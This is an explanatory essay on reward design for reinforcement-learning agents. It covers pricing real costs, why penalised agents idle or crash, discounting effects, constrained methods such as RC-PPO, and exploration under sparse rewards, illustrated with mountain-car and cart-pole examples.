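One reward function for traffic signals is minus the number of people delayed, with the same weight for someone on foot as for someone in a car or on a bus. In simulated off-peak traffic at three Melbourne junctions, pedestrians waited 77 seconds on average with this reward, compared with 317 under a fixed timing plan based only on vehicle numbers. The average delay per vehicle also fell, from 166 seconds to 98.

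The fixed plan wasn't a trained agent, so comparing against it gives weaker evidence about rewards than training the same agent with and without pedestrians in its reward would. Lights that respond to traffic would probably have helped everyone somewhat. But pedestrians' waiting time fell by 76%, compared with 41% for vehicle delay, as one would expect if the old plan had given no weight to pedestrians' time.

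Equal weights are also a judgement. They count 40 people on a full bus the same as 40 people waiting to cross, and a city that wanted to encourage walking might choose differently. The designer also has to notice that the reward function leaves out pedestrians before anyone can argue about their weight. For cases where nobody can list every cost, Knox and colleagues mention a proposal to penalise an agent's overall impact on its surroundings, but warn that this may cause some of the same problems as reward shaping.

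### Which prices can someone check?

So a cost-only reward still depends on human judgement, and the costs people assign can be wrong by a factor of thousands. Its advantage is that people can check the cost assigned to a real loss against evidence about that loss.

The battery is an easy case because the cost of wear can be calculated from the price of a new one. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems based on real tasks, includes an electricity-trading agent whose reward includes trading profit and a charge for battery wear. Suppose a new battery costs €10,000 and the owner will need it when the old one has lost 20% of its capacity. Each percentage point of lost capacity then costs €500. If one cycle of charging and discharging uses up 0.01 points, the wear costs €5, so a trade that earns €4 isn't worth making. Without the charge for wear, an agent would make that trade 2,000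 times, earn €8,000 and leave the owner with a €10,000 bill.

Alibaba's weights are harder to check, but they can be converted into money. For a product that costs 100 yuan and sells 12 units a day, two days of turnover time correspond to 24 units, or 2,400 yuan of stock. Xie and colleagues report an estimated saving of 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs from holding 350 million yuan less stock, which is a rate of 3.8%. At that rate, 2,400 yuan of stock costs about 25 yuan over 100 days. Under the weights, two days of turnover time count the same as one percentage point on the stockout rate, which is one day in 100. The implied cost of a day that ends with an empty shelf is therefore about 25 yuan, before any storage costs.

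If the shop typically loses four sales on a day when it runs out of stock and would have made 10 yuan on each, the real loss is 40 yuan and the weight on stockouts may be too low. The number of lost sales is an estimate, but the shop could improve it, for instance by keeping extra stock for a few weeks and seeing how much more it sells.

Injuries and deaths have no market price, but governments assign them a monetary value when deciding which safety measures to pay for. Knox and colleagues note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes reducing someone's risk of death by one in a million worth $11.60. People can reasonably dispute the valuation, but they know what it means, which is not true of a crash penalty of 10 points. For this reason, the researchers suggest expressing every term of a driving reward in money. They knew of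 nobody who had trained a self-driving car that way.

Where money is a poor guide, designers can compare the reward with what people say they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested its measure of this agreement in a small study of 11 practitioners who had to choose between reward functions. Having the measure raised their success rate at picking rewards that produced good policies by 41%.

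A bonus for good form, such as keeping a car centred in its lane, is much harder to check than a real cost. The most useful size for the bonus depends on the learning algorithm and how long it trains, whereas the price of a battery depends on neither. A designer can test whether the bonus helps only by measuring the real costs of the resulting policy.

Knox and colleagues also point out that an agent that gives up one real benefit for another can leave people better off if the weights are right, as when a car burns extra fuel to avoid a collision. But an agent that accepts higher real costs to earn more of the lane-centring bonus leaves them worse off. Nobody can correct this by finding the right weight for the bonus, because it doesn't have one.

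## Why do some agents charged for costs do nothing or end the episode early?

An agent penalized for everything it does can reduce its total penalty by doing less. It may stand still or end the episode to avoid further penalties, even when every penalty reflects a real cost. Sometimes the agent has never discovered a behavior that earns a higher return. In other cases, standing still or crashing does earn a higher return than completing the task.

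A designer can tell whether the learning or the reward is at fault by comparing the return of a policy that does the job with the return of the agent's own policy. If the good policy has the higher return, learning has failed. If it has the lower return, the agent has optimised its reward correctly, and the designer has to change the reward.

### A car that stays in the valley

In MountainCarContinuous, a standard test problem, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to build momentum. At each step the agent chooses a force $a$ between −1 and 1 and loses $0.1a^2$ in reward for the energy used. It gains 100 for reaching the flag. An episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 1,000 steps.

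The penalty for full force is 0.1 per step, so a car that reaches the flag after 100 steps at full force has a return of 100 − 10 = 90. A car that applies no force has a return of 0. The reward therefore ranks the two policies correctly.

An agent that has never reached the flag has no evidence of the reward of 100 for reaching it. It has seen only failed attempts, and a failed attempt at constant force $a$ returns $-100a^2$, which is −100 at full force, −25 at half force, −1 at a tenth and 0 at none. Because less force gives a better return, learning pushes the force towards zero, and a car that barely moves is even less likely to reach the flag by accident.

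Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) call this reward signal deceptive in *GEP-PG*. They ran 1,000 trials each of two versions of DDPG, which was then a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions. Within 50,000 steps, the version that explored by adding random noise to its actions reached the flag in only 22% of trials, while the version that added noise to the weights of its neural network reached it in 42%.

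Colas and colleagues compared these with a search method that ignored the reward while exploring. It tried random policies, recorded where the car went and how much energy it used, and varied those policies to produce different outcomes. On average it first reached the flag after about 3,800 steps, while its policies were still essentially random. They concluded that the problem is simple for an algorithm that isn't misled by the reward.

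The two methods also explore differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the energy charge. Running DDPG without the charge until its first success would have been a cleaner test. Still, the failure is clearly one of learning, since a policy worth 90 was available and most of the DDPG agents never found the flag.

Ignoring the reward doesn't work well on every task either. On a simulated running robot that receives a useful reward at every step, the same search alone scored 2,105, while DDPG with noise in its weights scored 4,961. The best score, 5,740, came from searching first and then training DDPG on the recorded attempts.

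With different numbers, staying in the valley would be the correct behavior. If reaching the flag gave a reward of 5 instead of 100, the 100-step drive would return −5 and standing still would be better. A low discount factor has the same effect. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 at the end of the drive is worth about 0.003 at the start, while the energy penalties still add up to about 1.

### Crashing to stop the charges

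An agent that can end the episode can also avoid costs by doing so. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, had to prevent this when they trained a cart-pole controller, which moves a cart along a track to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. They used a real machine built from industrial parts, so crashes mattered.

Most steps cost 0.01. Near the centre of the track the cost falls as the pole rises, and reaches zero when the pole is upright. Hitting either end of the track costs 1.0 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.98, an agent that stays on the track forever without ever raising the pole pays at most

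$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.98 + 0.98^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.98} = 0.5$$

A crash therefore has to cost more than 0.5, or an agent that hasn't yet learned to raise the pole will do better by crashing. Lange and colleagues chose 1.0 for this reason.

Suppose they had chosen 0.3. For simplicity, assume that every step costs 0.01 until the pole is upright and nothing afterwards, and that the swing-up takes 65 steps, about the average for the best policies in their five training runs. The cart is already next to the end of the track, so it can crash at once. The total costs are as follows.

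| Discount factor and crash cost | Crash now | Never raise the pole | Raise it and balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, crash costs 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.98, crash costs 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| No discounting, 400 steps, crash costs 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.65 |

With a crash cost of 0.3, crashing has the lowest total cost even for an agent that can balance the pole perfectly. More training won't help, because the reward is wrong. Without discounting, balancing has the lowest total cost, but an agent that hasn't discovered how to balance is choosing between costs of 1 and 4, so it crashes. In this case the agent has failed to learn, although a higher crash cost would have made that less likely.

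The crash cost needed to deter crashing also depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, staying on the track without raising the pole costs exactly 1.0, and at 0.995 it costs 2.0. Raising the discount factor without also raising the crash cost can therefore make crashing attractive.

Other charges can have the same effect. To protect the machine, Lange and colleagues charged 0.05 a step in a zone just before each end of the track. An agent that stayed in this zone forever would incur a total cost of 2.5, more than the cost of a crash. The cart can drive out again, but this has a lower total cost than crashing only if it takes no more than 14 steps, which is 0.7 seconds at the controller's rate of 20 decisions a second.

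A crash penalty of 0.3 is flawed because it leaves out losses that continue after the crash. In a factory, the owner of a broken machine pays for the repair and also loses production until the machine runs again. When a crash ends the episode, a cost-only reward should penalize the agent for both the repair and the lost production.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found the same problem in a simulated pendulum. When the agent incurred a cost at each step and the episode could end early, a false optimum appeared, which is a solution better than similar ones but not the best overall. In this solution, the agent moved the pendulum out of its permitted range, which ended the episode and stopped the costs. The paper argues that researchers have given too little attention to the danger of combining negative rewards with early endings, even though many test problems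 include an "alive bonus", a fixed reward for each step the agent keeps going.

### Adding a constant can change the best policy

An alive bonus adds a constant $k$ to every reward, so it raises the undiscounted return of a $T$-step episode by $kT$. Longer episodes therefore gain more, which can change the ranking of policies unless all episodes have the same length.

Take a delivery robot that pays 1 for every step, with an episode that ends on delivery or after 50 steps. Delivering in 10 steps returns −10, and wandering about until time runs out returns −50. Now add 2 to every reward. The quick delivery returns 10 and the wandering returns 50, so the best policy is never to deliver the parcel. (The earlier switch from rewards of 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 was safe because it applied only once per attempt.)

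Experiments in imitation learning, where an agent infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, show that the sign of the reward can lead agents to prolong an episode or end it early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared always-positive rewards, always-negative rewards and neutral rewards, which were designed to favour neither long nor short episodes. With positive rewards, the agents failed in every environment and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. In a task with several possible endings, negative rewards produced shorter episodes than neutral rewards but fewer successes, because some agents ended the episode without completing the task.

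A programming mistake can add a similar bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for such algorithms, notes that many implementations wrongly give the end of an episode a value of zero. In one of its tests, which has three states, the agent can move between two of them until time runs out or end the episode by entering the third. The agent should keep going in the version where every reward is +1 and stop in the version where every reward is −1. An algorithm biased toward short or long episodes does well on one version and badly on the other.

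One remedy is to treat a finished episode as if it continued in a state where nothing happens and every reward is zero. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests this for rewards learned from people's preferences, because the preferences don't determine what constant is added to each step's reward. If the designer then adds a constant to the reward for every step, including the steps after the end, all policies gain equally. In the delivery example, adding 2 to each of the 50 steps gives 90 for the quick delivery and 50 for wandering, so the quick delivery is still best.

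The designer still has to decide whether the reward should be zero after the episode ends. Zero is reasonable for a delivered parcel, but using it for the crashed cart would repeat the mistake of ignoring the lost production.

### A breakdown 200 steps away

Discounting can make an agent neglect a job even when the episode can't end early. Suppose a machine will break down in 200 steps at a cost of 100 unless the agent pays 5 for a service now, and there won't be another chance. With a discount factor of 0.98, the breakdown costs

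$$100 \times 0.98^{200} \approx 1.76$$

in today's terms, so the agent skips the service. At 0.999 the same breakdown costs about 82 and the agent pays for the service. The two choices are equally good at about 0.985.

The agent that skips the service has learned correctly, but its discount factor doesn't match the objective of its owner, who values next year's money as much as this year's and so loses 95. If the service were available at every step, the agent would put it off rather than skip it. With a discount factor of 0.98, paying 5 becomes worthwhile once the breakdown is 148 steps away. Waiting does no harm if the date of the breakdown is certain, but real machines break down at less predictable times.

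The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a step. At 0.98, costs more than about 50 steps away lose most of their weight. Fifty steps is two and a half seconds for the cart-pole but seven weeks for an agent that makes one decision a day. If the designer switches that agent to hourly decisions and keeps 0.98, 50 steps cover only about two days. Keeping the same discount per day would require an hourly factor of about 0.9992.

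Raising the discount factor can create other problems. Lange and colleagues preferred 0.98 to the 1.0 used in the original version of their algorithm, because without discounting the estimated costs can grow without limit unless the task is short or the designer takes precautions. A higher factor also increases the total cost of never raising the pole. At 0.999 that total is 10, so a crash cost of 1.0 would be far too low.

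### Making success a requirement

Standing still and crashing are attractive because success and cost are parts of the same sum, so a large enough saving can make up for not doing the job. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, make success a constraint instead. Their algorithm, RC-PPO, looks for the cheapest policy among those that reach the goal and avoid unsafe states. It works in four steps:

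1. Give the agent a budget $z$ at the start of each attempt and subtract every cost from it as the attempt goes on.
2. Count the attempt as a success only if the agent reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state or overspending the budget.
3. Train one policy on many different starting budgets.
4. For each starting position, find the smallest budget that the trained agent can still succeed with, and run the policy with that budget.

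In the mountain car problem, suppose the car needs at least 10 units of energy to reach the flag. It can succeed with a budget of 50 but not with a budget of 5. The algorithm can repeatedly halve the range, trying 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, until it gets close to 10. A car that stands still keeps its whole budget but never counts as a success. Costs are also not discounted for delay, so a breakdown with a cost of 100 uses up 100 units of the budget, however late it happens.

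So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated tasks, including swinging up a pendulum and flying a drone through wind. RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as the best existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost. On the pendulum it saved energy by building up the swing slowly, and in the wind task it first let the drone travel downwind.

The pendulum results also show how hard it is to choose a weight for costs in an ordinary reward. The researchers trained PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with a reward of 20 for reaching the goal minus the energy cost times a fixed weight. At a weight of 0.1, the agent always reached the goal, but its additional energy cost was 98, compared with 35 for RC-PPO. At a weight of 10, it reached the goal in only 31% of attempts, and SAC, another common algorithm, did so in 21%.

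With a cost weight of 10, even RC-PPO's low-cost swing-up would lose about 350 points to gain 20. An agent that left the pendulum hanging would score better, so the agents trained with the high weight were probably optimising a badly set reward rather than failing to learn. So and colleagues also tried PPO with goal rewards from 2 to 20,000, various penalties for not being at the goal, and three cost weights, but no combination matched RC-PPO's balance of success and cost.

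In some problems, no weight on cost makes the agent follow the lowest-cost policy that always succeeds. Suppose an agent starts at A or B with equal probability. From A, it can reach one goal at a cost of 10 or another at a cost of 20. From B, it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 or give up at no cost. The policy we want reaches the cost-10 goal from A and the cost-30 goal from B. Let the reward be 10 for reaching the cost-10 goal and 20 for reaching either of the others, minus $w$ times the cost. The agent then chooses the cost-10 goal from A only if $w$ is above 1, and goes to the goal from B only if $w$ is below 2/3.

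The example depends on giving different rewards for different goals. If every goal gave a reward of 20, any weight between 0 and 2/3 would produce the right policy. Without discounting, a designer can often get the same result as the constraint by giving one large reward for success, provided the agent can reach the goal with certainty.

Discounting can make an agent waste energy even when every route earns the same reward for success. Suppose that reward is 20 and the discount factor is 0.99. A fast route takes 50 steps and 5 units of energy, and a slow one takes 150 steps and 2 units. At the start of the episode, the discounted reward is 12.1 for the fast route and 4.4 for the slow one, so the agent uses 3 extra units of energy to arrive sooner. A larger reward increases the incentive to hurry. RC-PPO would choose the slow route, which is right if the owner cares about energy and not about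 time.

Part of RC-PPO's advantage may come from training with a measure of how far the agent is from the goal. The ordinary methods lacked this measure when they were rewarded only for arriving, and their success rates were very low. For this reason, So and colleagues repeated the tests with distance-based shaping added to the other methods' rewards. The claim that RC-PPO achieves lower costs at similar success rates comes from this fairer comparison.

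RC-PPO's theory assumes that an action always has the same effect in the same state. When the researchers added a lot of random noise to the pendulum's controls, RC-PPO still always reached the goal, but its additional cost rose from 35 to 133. The best competing method's additional cost was 150, so RC-PPO lost most of its advantage. RC-PPO also has no way to make the agent fail safely rather than dangerously when it can't reach the goal.

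### How often must the agent succeed?

In an unpredictable environment, there may be no policy that guarantees success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires success with at least a chosen probability $p$. Where the agent's estimated chance of success is high enough, the paper's algorithm, RAPCPO, reduces costs while trying to maintain that chance. Elsewhere it focuses on raising that chance.

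Discounting makes that chance hard to estimate. At a discount factor of 0.99, a certain success 200 steps away counts as $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average discount over successful attempts. The corrected estimate is more realistic but, unlike the discounted one, can exceed the true chance, so setting $p$ to 0.9 doesn't guarantee success nine times out of ten.

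With the same amount of training, RAPCPO reached the goal in 78% of attempts on a simulated navigation task, compared with 62% for RC-PPO. On a simulated aircraft task, RAPCPO reached it in 89% of attempts and RC-PPO in 74%. Neither task included random noise, so the gains don't come only from handling uncertainty. RC-PPO improves with longer training, and the researchers gave it twice as many training rounds as RAPCPO in their main comparisons.

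They then varied $p$ on a simulated hopping robot with 10% noise in its actions. At $p = 0$ nothing required the robot to reach the goal, so it correctly kept its costs very low by hardly moving. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 produced high success rates at moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards the cost rose sharply, but the robot succeeded only slightly more often.

The designer therefore still has to choose a number, but a required success rate is easier to discuss with an owner than a weight on energy. Such a requirement suits jobs that the owner wants done almost regardless of the expense. A delivery firm that would rather refund a customer than spend €500 delivering one parcel should set a penalty for failure instead.

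## Why is a good policy hard to find when the reward gives no direction?

An agent can't improve while every attempt has the same return, as with the maintenance agent whose machine survived a month on each schedule. Adding a time penalty doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for finding a charging point in a building and loses 0.01 for every second of a ten-minute attempt. Every failed attempt returns −6, whatever route the robot took, so an agent that compares whole attempts can't determine from these failures whether one route was better than another.

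The agent therefore has to reach the goal by accident before it can start to improve. The time this takes can differ enormously between tasks, even those of the same length.

### Two tasks of twenty steps

In the first task, the agent has to reach a goal 20 steps along a corridor. A wall blocks the way behind the start, so from there it always steps forward. Everywhere else, it moves forward or back with equal probability. Let $x$ be its distance from the start. A random step changes $x^2$ to either $(x+1)^2$ or $(x-1)^2$, and the average of these is $x^2 + 1$. A step from the start also raises $x^2$ by 1, from 0 to 1. So $x^2$ grows by 1 per step on average, and since it is $20^2 = 400$ at the goal, the agent needs 400 steps on average to get there.

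The second task is a lock with two buttons. The agent has to press the right one 20 times in a row, and any wrong press resets the lock. Let $E_k$ be the average number of presses it takes to get $k$ right in a row. The agent first has to get $k-1$ right and then press once more, and half the time that press is wrong and it has to start again:

$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_k = 2E_{k-1} + 2 = 2^{k+1} - 2$$

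For $k = 20$ this is 2,097,150 presses. At 20 decisions a second, the agent would get through the corridor in 20 seconds and open the lock after 29 hours. If both tasks were twice as long, the corridor would take 80 seconds and the lock about 3,500 years.

Even after opening the lock once, a learner that passes credit back one step at a time has learned only which button to press last, and its second success takes another million presses on average.

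Many practical tasks are more like the corridor. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) offers an explanation of why random exploration works as often as it does. In many environments, an agent can choose the best action by estimating how well random behaviour would do after each one, sometimes refining the estimates a few times first. The experience it needs grows exponentially only with the number of steps it has to look ahead, which is usually far smaller than the length of the task.

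Suppose, for instance, that an agent halfway along the corridor takes one step and then walks at random. It needs 279 more steps on average if the first step was forward and 319 if it was back, and it can detect that difference of 40 steps fairly quickly. On the lock, random pressing takes another 2,097,148 presses on average after a correct first press and 2,097,150 after a wrong one, a difference too small for any agent to notice.

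### Sparse rewards and unrewarded subgoals

The rewards in the two tasks are about equally sparse, since just one of the 39 possible moves in the corridor and one of the 40 possible presses on the lock earns anything. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain why the lock is harder, although researchers often blame sparse rewards for difficulties like this.

In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) argue that reward sparsity on its own is a poor measure of difficulty. They define reward density as the share of possible moves that earn more than the usual amount. In one example, an agent moves at random on a grid of 25 squares, where 3 of the 101 possible moves lead to the exit and earn a reward. Removing up to four unrewarded moves raised the density from 2.97% to as much as 3.09%, but the agent reached the exit less often.

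The change in density was tiny, and the task got harder because useful moves were no longer available. Density therefore can't be the only thing that matters, but frequent rewards may still help.

Their second argument concerns subgoals that earn no extra reward. They define a bottleneck as a smallest possible set of moves such that every route from the start to the goal uses at least one of them. If none of those moves earns more than the usual reward, the bottleneck has "zero-incentive dynamics". In Hungry-Thirsty, drinking was such a subgoal when only hunger affected the reward.

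Molinghen and Lenaerts tested this in a game in which several agents have to cross laser beams together. Each agent can block beams of its own colour so that the others can pass, but dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The reward is 1 for collecting a gem or reaching the exit, −1 for a death, which also ends the episode, and 0 for crossing a beam.

On a map with four agents and three lasers, the researchers trained five algorithms for 4 million steps each, with 16 repetitions. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX are general methods for training cooperating agents. HAVEN and MASER look for useful subgoals by themselves, and had beaten VDN and QMIX on a benchmark based on the game StarCraft. On this map, neither did better than VDN, which earlier work had found unable to complete it. When the researchers added a potential-based reward for crossing each laser, all five algorithms learned to get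 every agent to the exit.

HAVEN and MASER failed, probably because they rely on rewards to recognise subgoals. MASER, for example, picks out states with a high expected return, so it doesn't pick out a laser crossing until some agents have gone on to collect what lies behind the laser.

The timing of the extra reward also mattered. On a smaller map with two lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts trained VDN agents for 300,000 steps and gave the reward either immediately or one to four steps after the crossing. The reward was equally dense in every version, but agents did better the sooner it came. The results were averaged over 30 repetitions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, all the training experiments used maps from a single game.

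Unrewarded subgoals can't fully explain the difficulty either. Every forward step in the corridor except the last is an unrewarded bottleneck by their definition, yet the corridor is easy. How much progress a mistake loses seems to matter at least as much. A wrong step in the corridor loses one step of progress, while pressing the wrong button on the lock or walking into the wrong laser loses all of it.

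A designer who insists that rewards reflect real costs can't fix the laser game by rewarding crossings, because a crossing has no value to anyone until the agents reach the exit. The agents need some other way to learn that crossing is useful.

### A charge for every step can help the agent explore

Costs can sometimes provide that help themselves. Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. In the simplest version, the agent always takes the action with the highest entry, breaks ties arbitrarily, and then replaces the entry it used:

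$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received and $s'$ is the state it has moved to.

Suppose every entry starts at zero. If the agent earns a reward only at the goal, every update before its first success leaves the entries at zero. All choices stay tied, so an agent that breaks ties at random presses buttons at random and needs two million presses. An agent that always breaks ties in favour of the left button may never open the lock.

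If every press now gives a reward of −1, a button's entry drops to −1 after one wrong press. The other button's entry is still 0, so the agent tries that button next. Actions the agent has tried look worse than ones it hasn't, which pushes it to explore.

Earlier work had concluded that an agent with no initial knowledge could need exponentially many steps to reach a goal, even where every action has a fixed effect, unless the designer added something to the learning method. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that penalizing each action is enough to avoid this. Their earlier paper, *Exploration with and without a Map*, shows that with $n$ states, the number of steps then grows no faster than $n^3$, wherever the goal is and however the agent breaks ties.

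For a particular task the limit can be much lower. One example is the lock without discounting, with a display that shows how many right presses the agent has made in a row. No entry can fall below minus the fewest presses needed to open the lock, counting the press that the entry describes. For the right presses these numbers run from 20 down to 1 and add up to 210. For a wrong press the number is always 21, one for the mistake and 20 to open the lock from the beginning. There are 20 places to make a wrong press, which adds 420. The entries can therefore fall by 630 in total.

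The sum of all the entries minus the highest entry in the agent's current state starts at 0 and can't go below −630. It falls by exactly 1 with every press that changes the display. Only a wrong press at the very beginning leaves the display unchanged, and the agent can make that mistake at most 21 times before the entry for that press reaches the limit. So the agent opens the lock within 630 + 21 = 651 presses. The same calculation for the corridor gives at most 438 steps.

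| | Corridor | Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution | 20 | 20 |
| Random actions, on average | 400 | 2,097,150 |
| Charge for every step, at most | 438 | 651 |

The charge makes little difference in the corridor, where wandering works well enough, and an enormous one on the lock.

Koenig and Simmons also showed that no algorithm can improve on the $n^3$ growth rate in the worst case if it has to try an action before it knows its effect. Their example is a row of states in which each state has one action that leads forward and one that leads back to each earlier state. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first and needs $(n^3 - n)/6$ steps, or 1,540 for a row of 21 states.

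An agent that remembers where its actions led can still do better in some environments, by taking the shortest known path to the nearest action it hasn't tried. In another of their examples, with 101 states, plain Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while an agent with this memory needs at most 3,974. Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026) use the same idea in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They start each episode by sending the agent to a subgoal at the edge of the area it knows, and it explores from there. They still describe exploration with sparse rewards as a fundamental challenge.

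### When the guarantee fails

The help comes from the gap between the starting values and what the agent then experiences, so a step penalty isn't necessary. Koenig and Simmons found that changing the starting values also works. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal, the discount factor is 0.9 and every action's value starts at 1. When an action leads to an unexplored state, its value falls to 0.9, so untried actions look better, as they did with the penalty.

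Starting values that are too low can also cancel the benefit of a penalty. With a penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.98, an agent that never reaches the goal has a return of −50. If every action's value starts lower than that, at −100, the value of the first action the agent tries in a state rises to −1 − 98 = −99. The untried actions are still at −100, so the agent chooses the same action again whenever it returns to that state.

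The penalty must also apply to every action. The mountain car task penalized force but not standing still, so the agent learned to stop moving.

The $n^3$ bound assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that each action always has the same effect in the same state, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out fatal mistakes. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study robots that can fall down a staircase or a steep slope. For such a robot, arriving usually matters far more than arriving quickly, but a penalty for every step mainly rewards speed. If a fall ends the episode without an extra penalty, a short route past the stairs can incur a smaller total penalty than a long safe one.

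Randomness is less of an obstacle. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated list of results, includes a 1998 proof by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh that an agent can explore efficiently in a broad class of environments where actions have uncertain effects, though their algorithm is not plain Q-learning.

Modern agents lose the guarantee mostly because they use neural networks. The proof needs a separate table entry for each action in each state, so that lowering one entry doesn't change the others. A network calculates all its estimates from the same weights. When an agent learns that one action has a cost, the network may also lower its estimates for similar actions that the agent has never tried, and these may include the one that leads to the goal. Designers use networks because they generalise in this way, and because a table can't list every state when measurements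 such as angles and speeds are continuous.

### Finding the goal on a real cart-pole

The cart-pole experiments by Lange and colleagues show how much direction from the reward matters on a physical machine. Their usual cost falls gradually as the pole rises. This gradual fall is a heuristic, since the owner gains nothing from a pole that is halfway up.

For comparison, the researchers tried a "time-optimal" cost without the heuristic. Each step had a cost of 0.01 until the pole was near the top and the cart near the centre, and zero while they stayed there. The costs near the ends of the track were unchanged. The target zone was wide, about 66 degrees to either side of upright, but the agent got no signal from the cost that it was getting closer.

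They ran each version five times. They then repeated the time-optimal version twice, adding to the agent's training data a single recorded episode in which a trained policy reached the target. The episode had the same costs as the rest of the data, and the agent received no reward for imitating it.

| | Gradual cost | Time-optimal cost | Time-optimal cost and one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
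| Successful runs | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Episodes before the best policy, on average | 93 | 162 | 90 |
| Steps to raise the pole and keep it up | 66 | 68 | 64 |
| Average angle from upright while balancing | 1.56° | 2.20° | 1.53° |

(The figures for the time-optimal cost leave out the failed run.)

With the time-optimal cost, four of the five agents first found the target after about 45, 70, 145 and 210 episodes, and the fifth never found it in 300. All five received a cost at almost every step. This might have driven them to explore if they had used a table of values in a simpler environment, but on this machine it gave the fifth agent nothing to learn from.

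Once an agent had found the target, it improved about as fast as those with the gradual cost. The time-optimal cost made learning hard only at the beginning, and the demonstration removed that difficulty. Only two runs used a demonstration, which is very few, but in both the agent learned faster than three of the four agents that succeeded without one. This result is consistent with the other evidence.

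The heuristic did no measurable harm here, as both groups took about the same time to swing the pole up. Lange and colleagues had pointed out that it could, because an agent might save costs by raising the pole partway quickly even if it then took longer to reach the top. The gradual cost also produced steadier balancing, as one would expect, since the time-optimal cost doesn't distinguish between a pole that is exactly upright and one that leans a little. The researchers advise against learning from scratch with the time-optimal cost on industrial machines, where time is expensive and a run in which the agent learns nothing is a serious loss.

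Under both costs, agents could get stuck spinning the pole, because a spinning pole spends part of each turn near the top and so costs less than one that hangs still. Almost all the agents went through a phase of spinning it faster and faster. In the experiments they all got past this phase eventually, but agents with a much smaller neural network, trained on the gradual cost, were stuck in it for about 200 episodes.

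### Changing the cost after the agent has succeeded

If a heuristic mainly helps the agent find the goal, the designer can remove it afterwards. Lange and colleagues did this with one of their trained agents. Their algorithm stores every step the agent has taken as a state, an action and the next state. The cost depends only on the next state, so whenever the researchers changed the cost function, they could recalculate the cost of every old step and keep all of the agent's experience.

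They first increased the number of available actions from 3 to 33, so the cart could move more gently or more forcefully, then changed the cost in stages.

| Change | Episode | Steps to raise the pole and keep it up | Average angle from upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, gradual cost | 134 | 71.4 | 1.24° |
| More actions, no further training | 134 | 64.2 | 0.77° |
| Time-optimal cost | 136 | 54.4 | 0.85° |
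| Gradual cost inside the target zone only | 179 | 70.2 | 0.93° |
| Much narrower target zone | 280 | 50.4 | 0.60° |
| Tiny charge for any movement | 341 | 46.2 | 0.54° |

The agent soon swung the pole up faster under the time-optimal cost, but its balancing slowly got worse because nothing now penalised a slight lean. The researchers therefore restored the gradual cost inside the target zone, where it measures how well the agent is balancing the pole rather than how close it is to starting. Finally, they added an energy penalty of a thousandth of the normal cost of a step, which made the movements smoother. A similar penalty kept the mountain car in its valley, but this agent had already learned how to succeed before the penalty was added.

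The final agent was much better than the original, but the table doesn't isolate how much of the improvement came from the costs. The extra actions alone accounted for most of the improvement in balancing, and the researchers also raised the discount factor to 0.999 and lowered the learning rate. A discount factor that high could make crashing the better option for an untrained agent, but this agent could already swing the pole up at a much lower cost than crashing.

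In a more drastic change, the researchers collected no new experience. They took the first 134 episodes from one run, in which the agent had been learning to raise the pole, and recalculated every cost for the opposite task of bringing a swinging pole to rest. A new network trained only on these records learned to stop the pole after a few swings. So one reward can lead an agent to useful experience and another can determine its final policy, provided the experience covers what the agent needs to learn the second task.

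### Rare disasters leave little to learn from

When the informative event is a disaster, the designer can't expect the agent to improve quickly once it finds one. An agent can learn what to do from a single success, but it learns very little from a single breakdown about which maintenance schedule is better, because machines on a good schedule sometimes break down too.

Suppose the maintenance agent's machine breaks down on average once every two years on one schedule and once every four years on another. Over $T$ years on each schedule, the expected numbers of breakdowns are $T/2$ and $T/4$, a difference of $T/4$. If breakdowns are independent, the standard deviation of that difference is about $\sqrt{T/2 + T/4}$. The expected difference reaches twice the standard deviation when $T$ is 48, so the agent needs about 48 years of operation on each schedule to be reasonably sure which is better.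 An owner with 200 machines, half on each schedule, could collect that much data in about six months.

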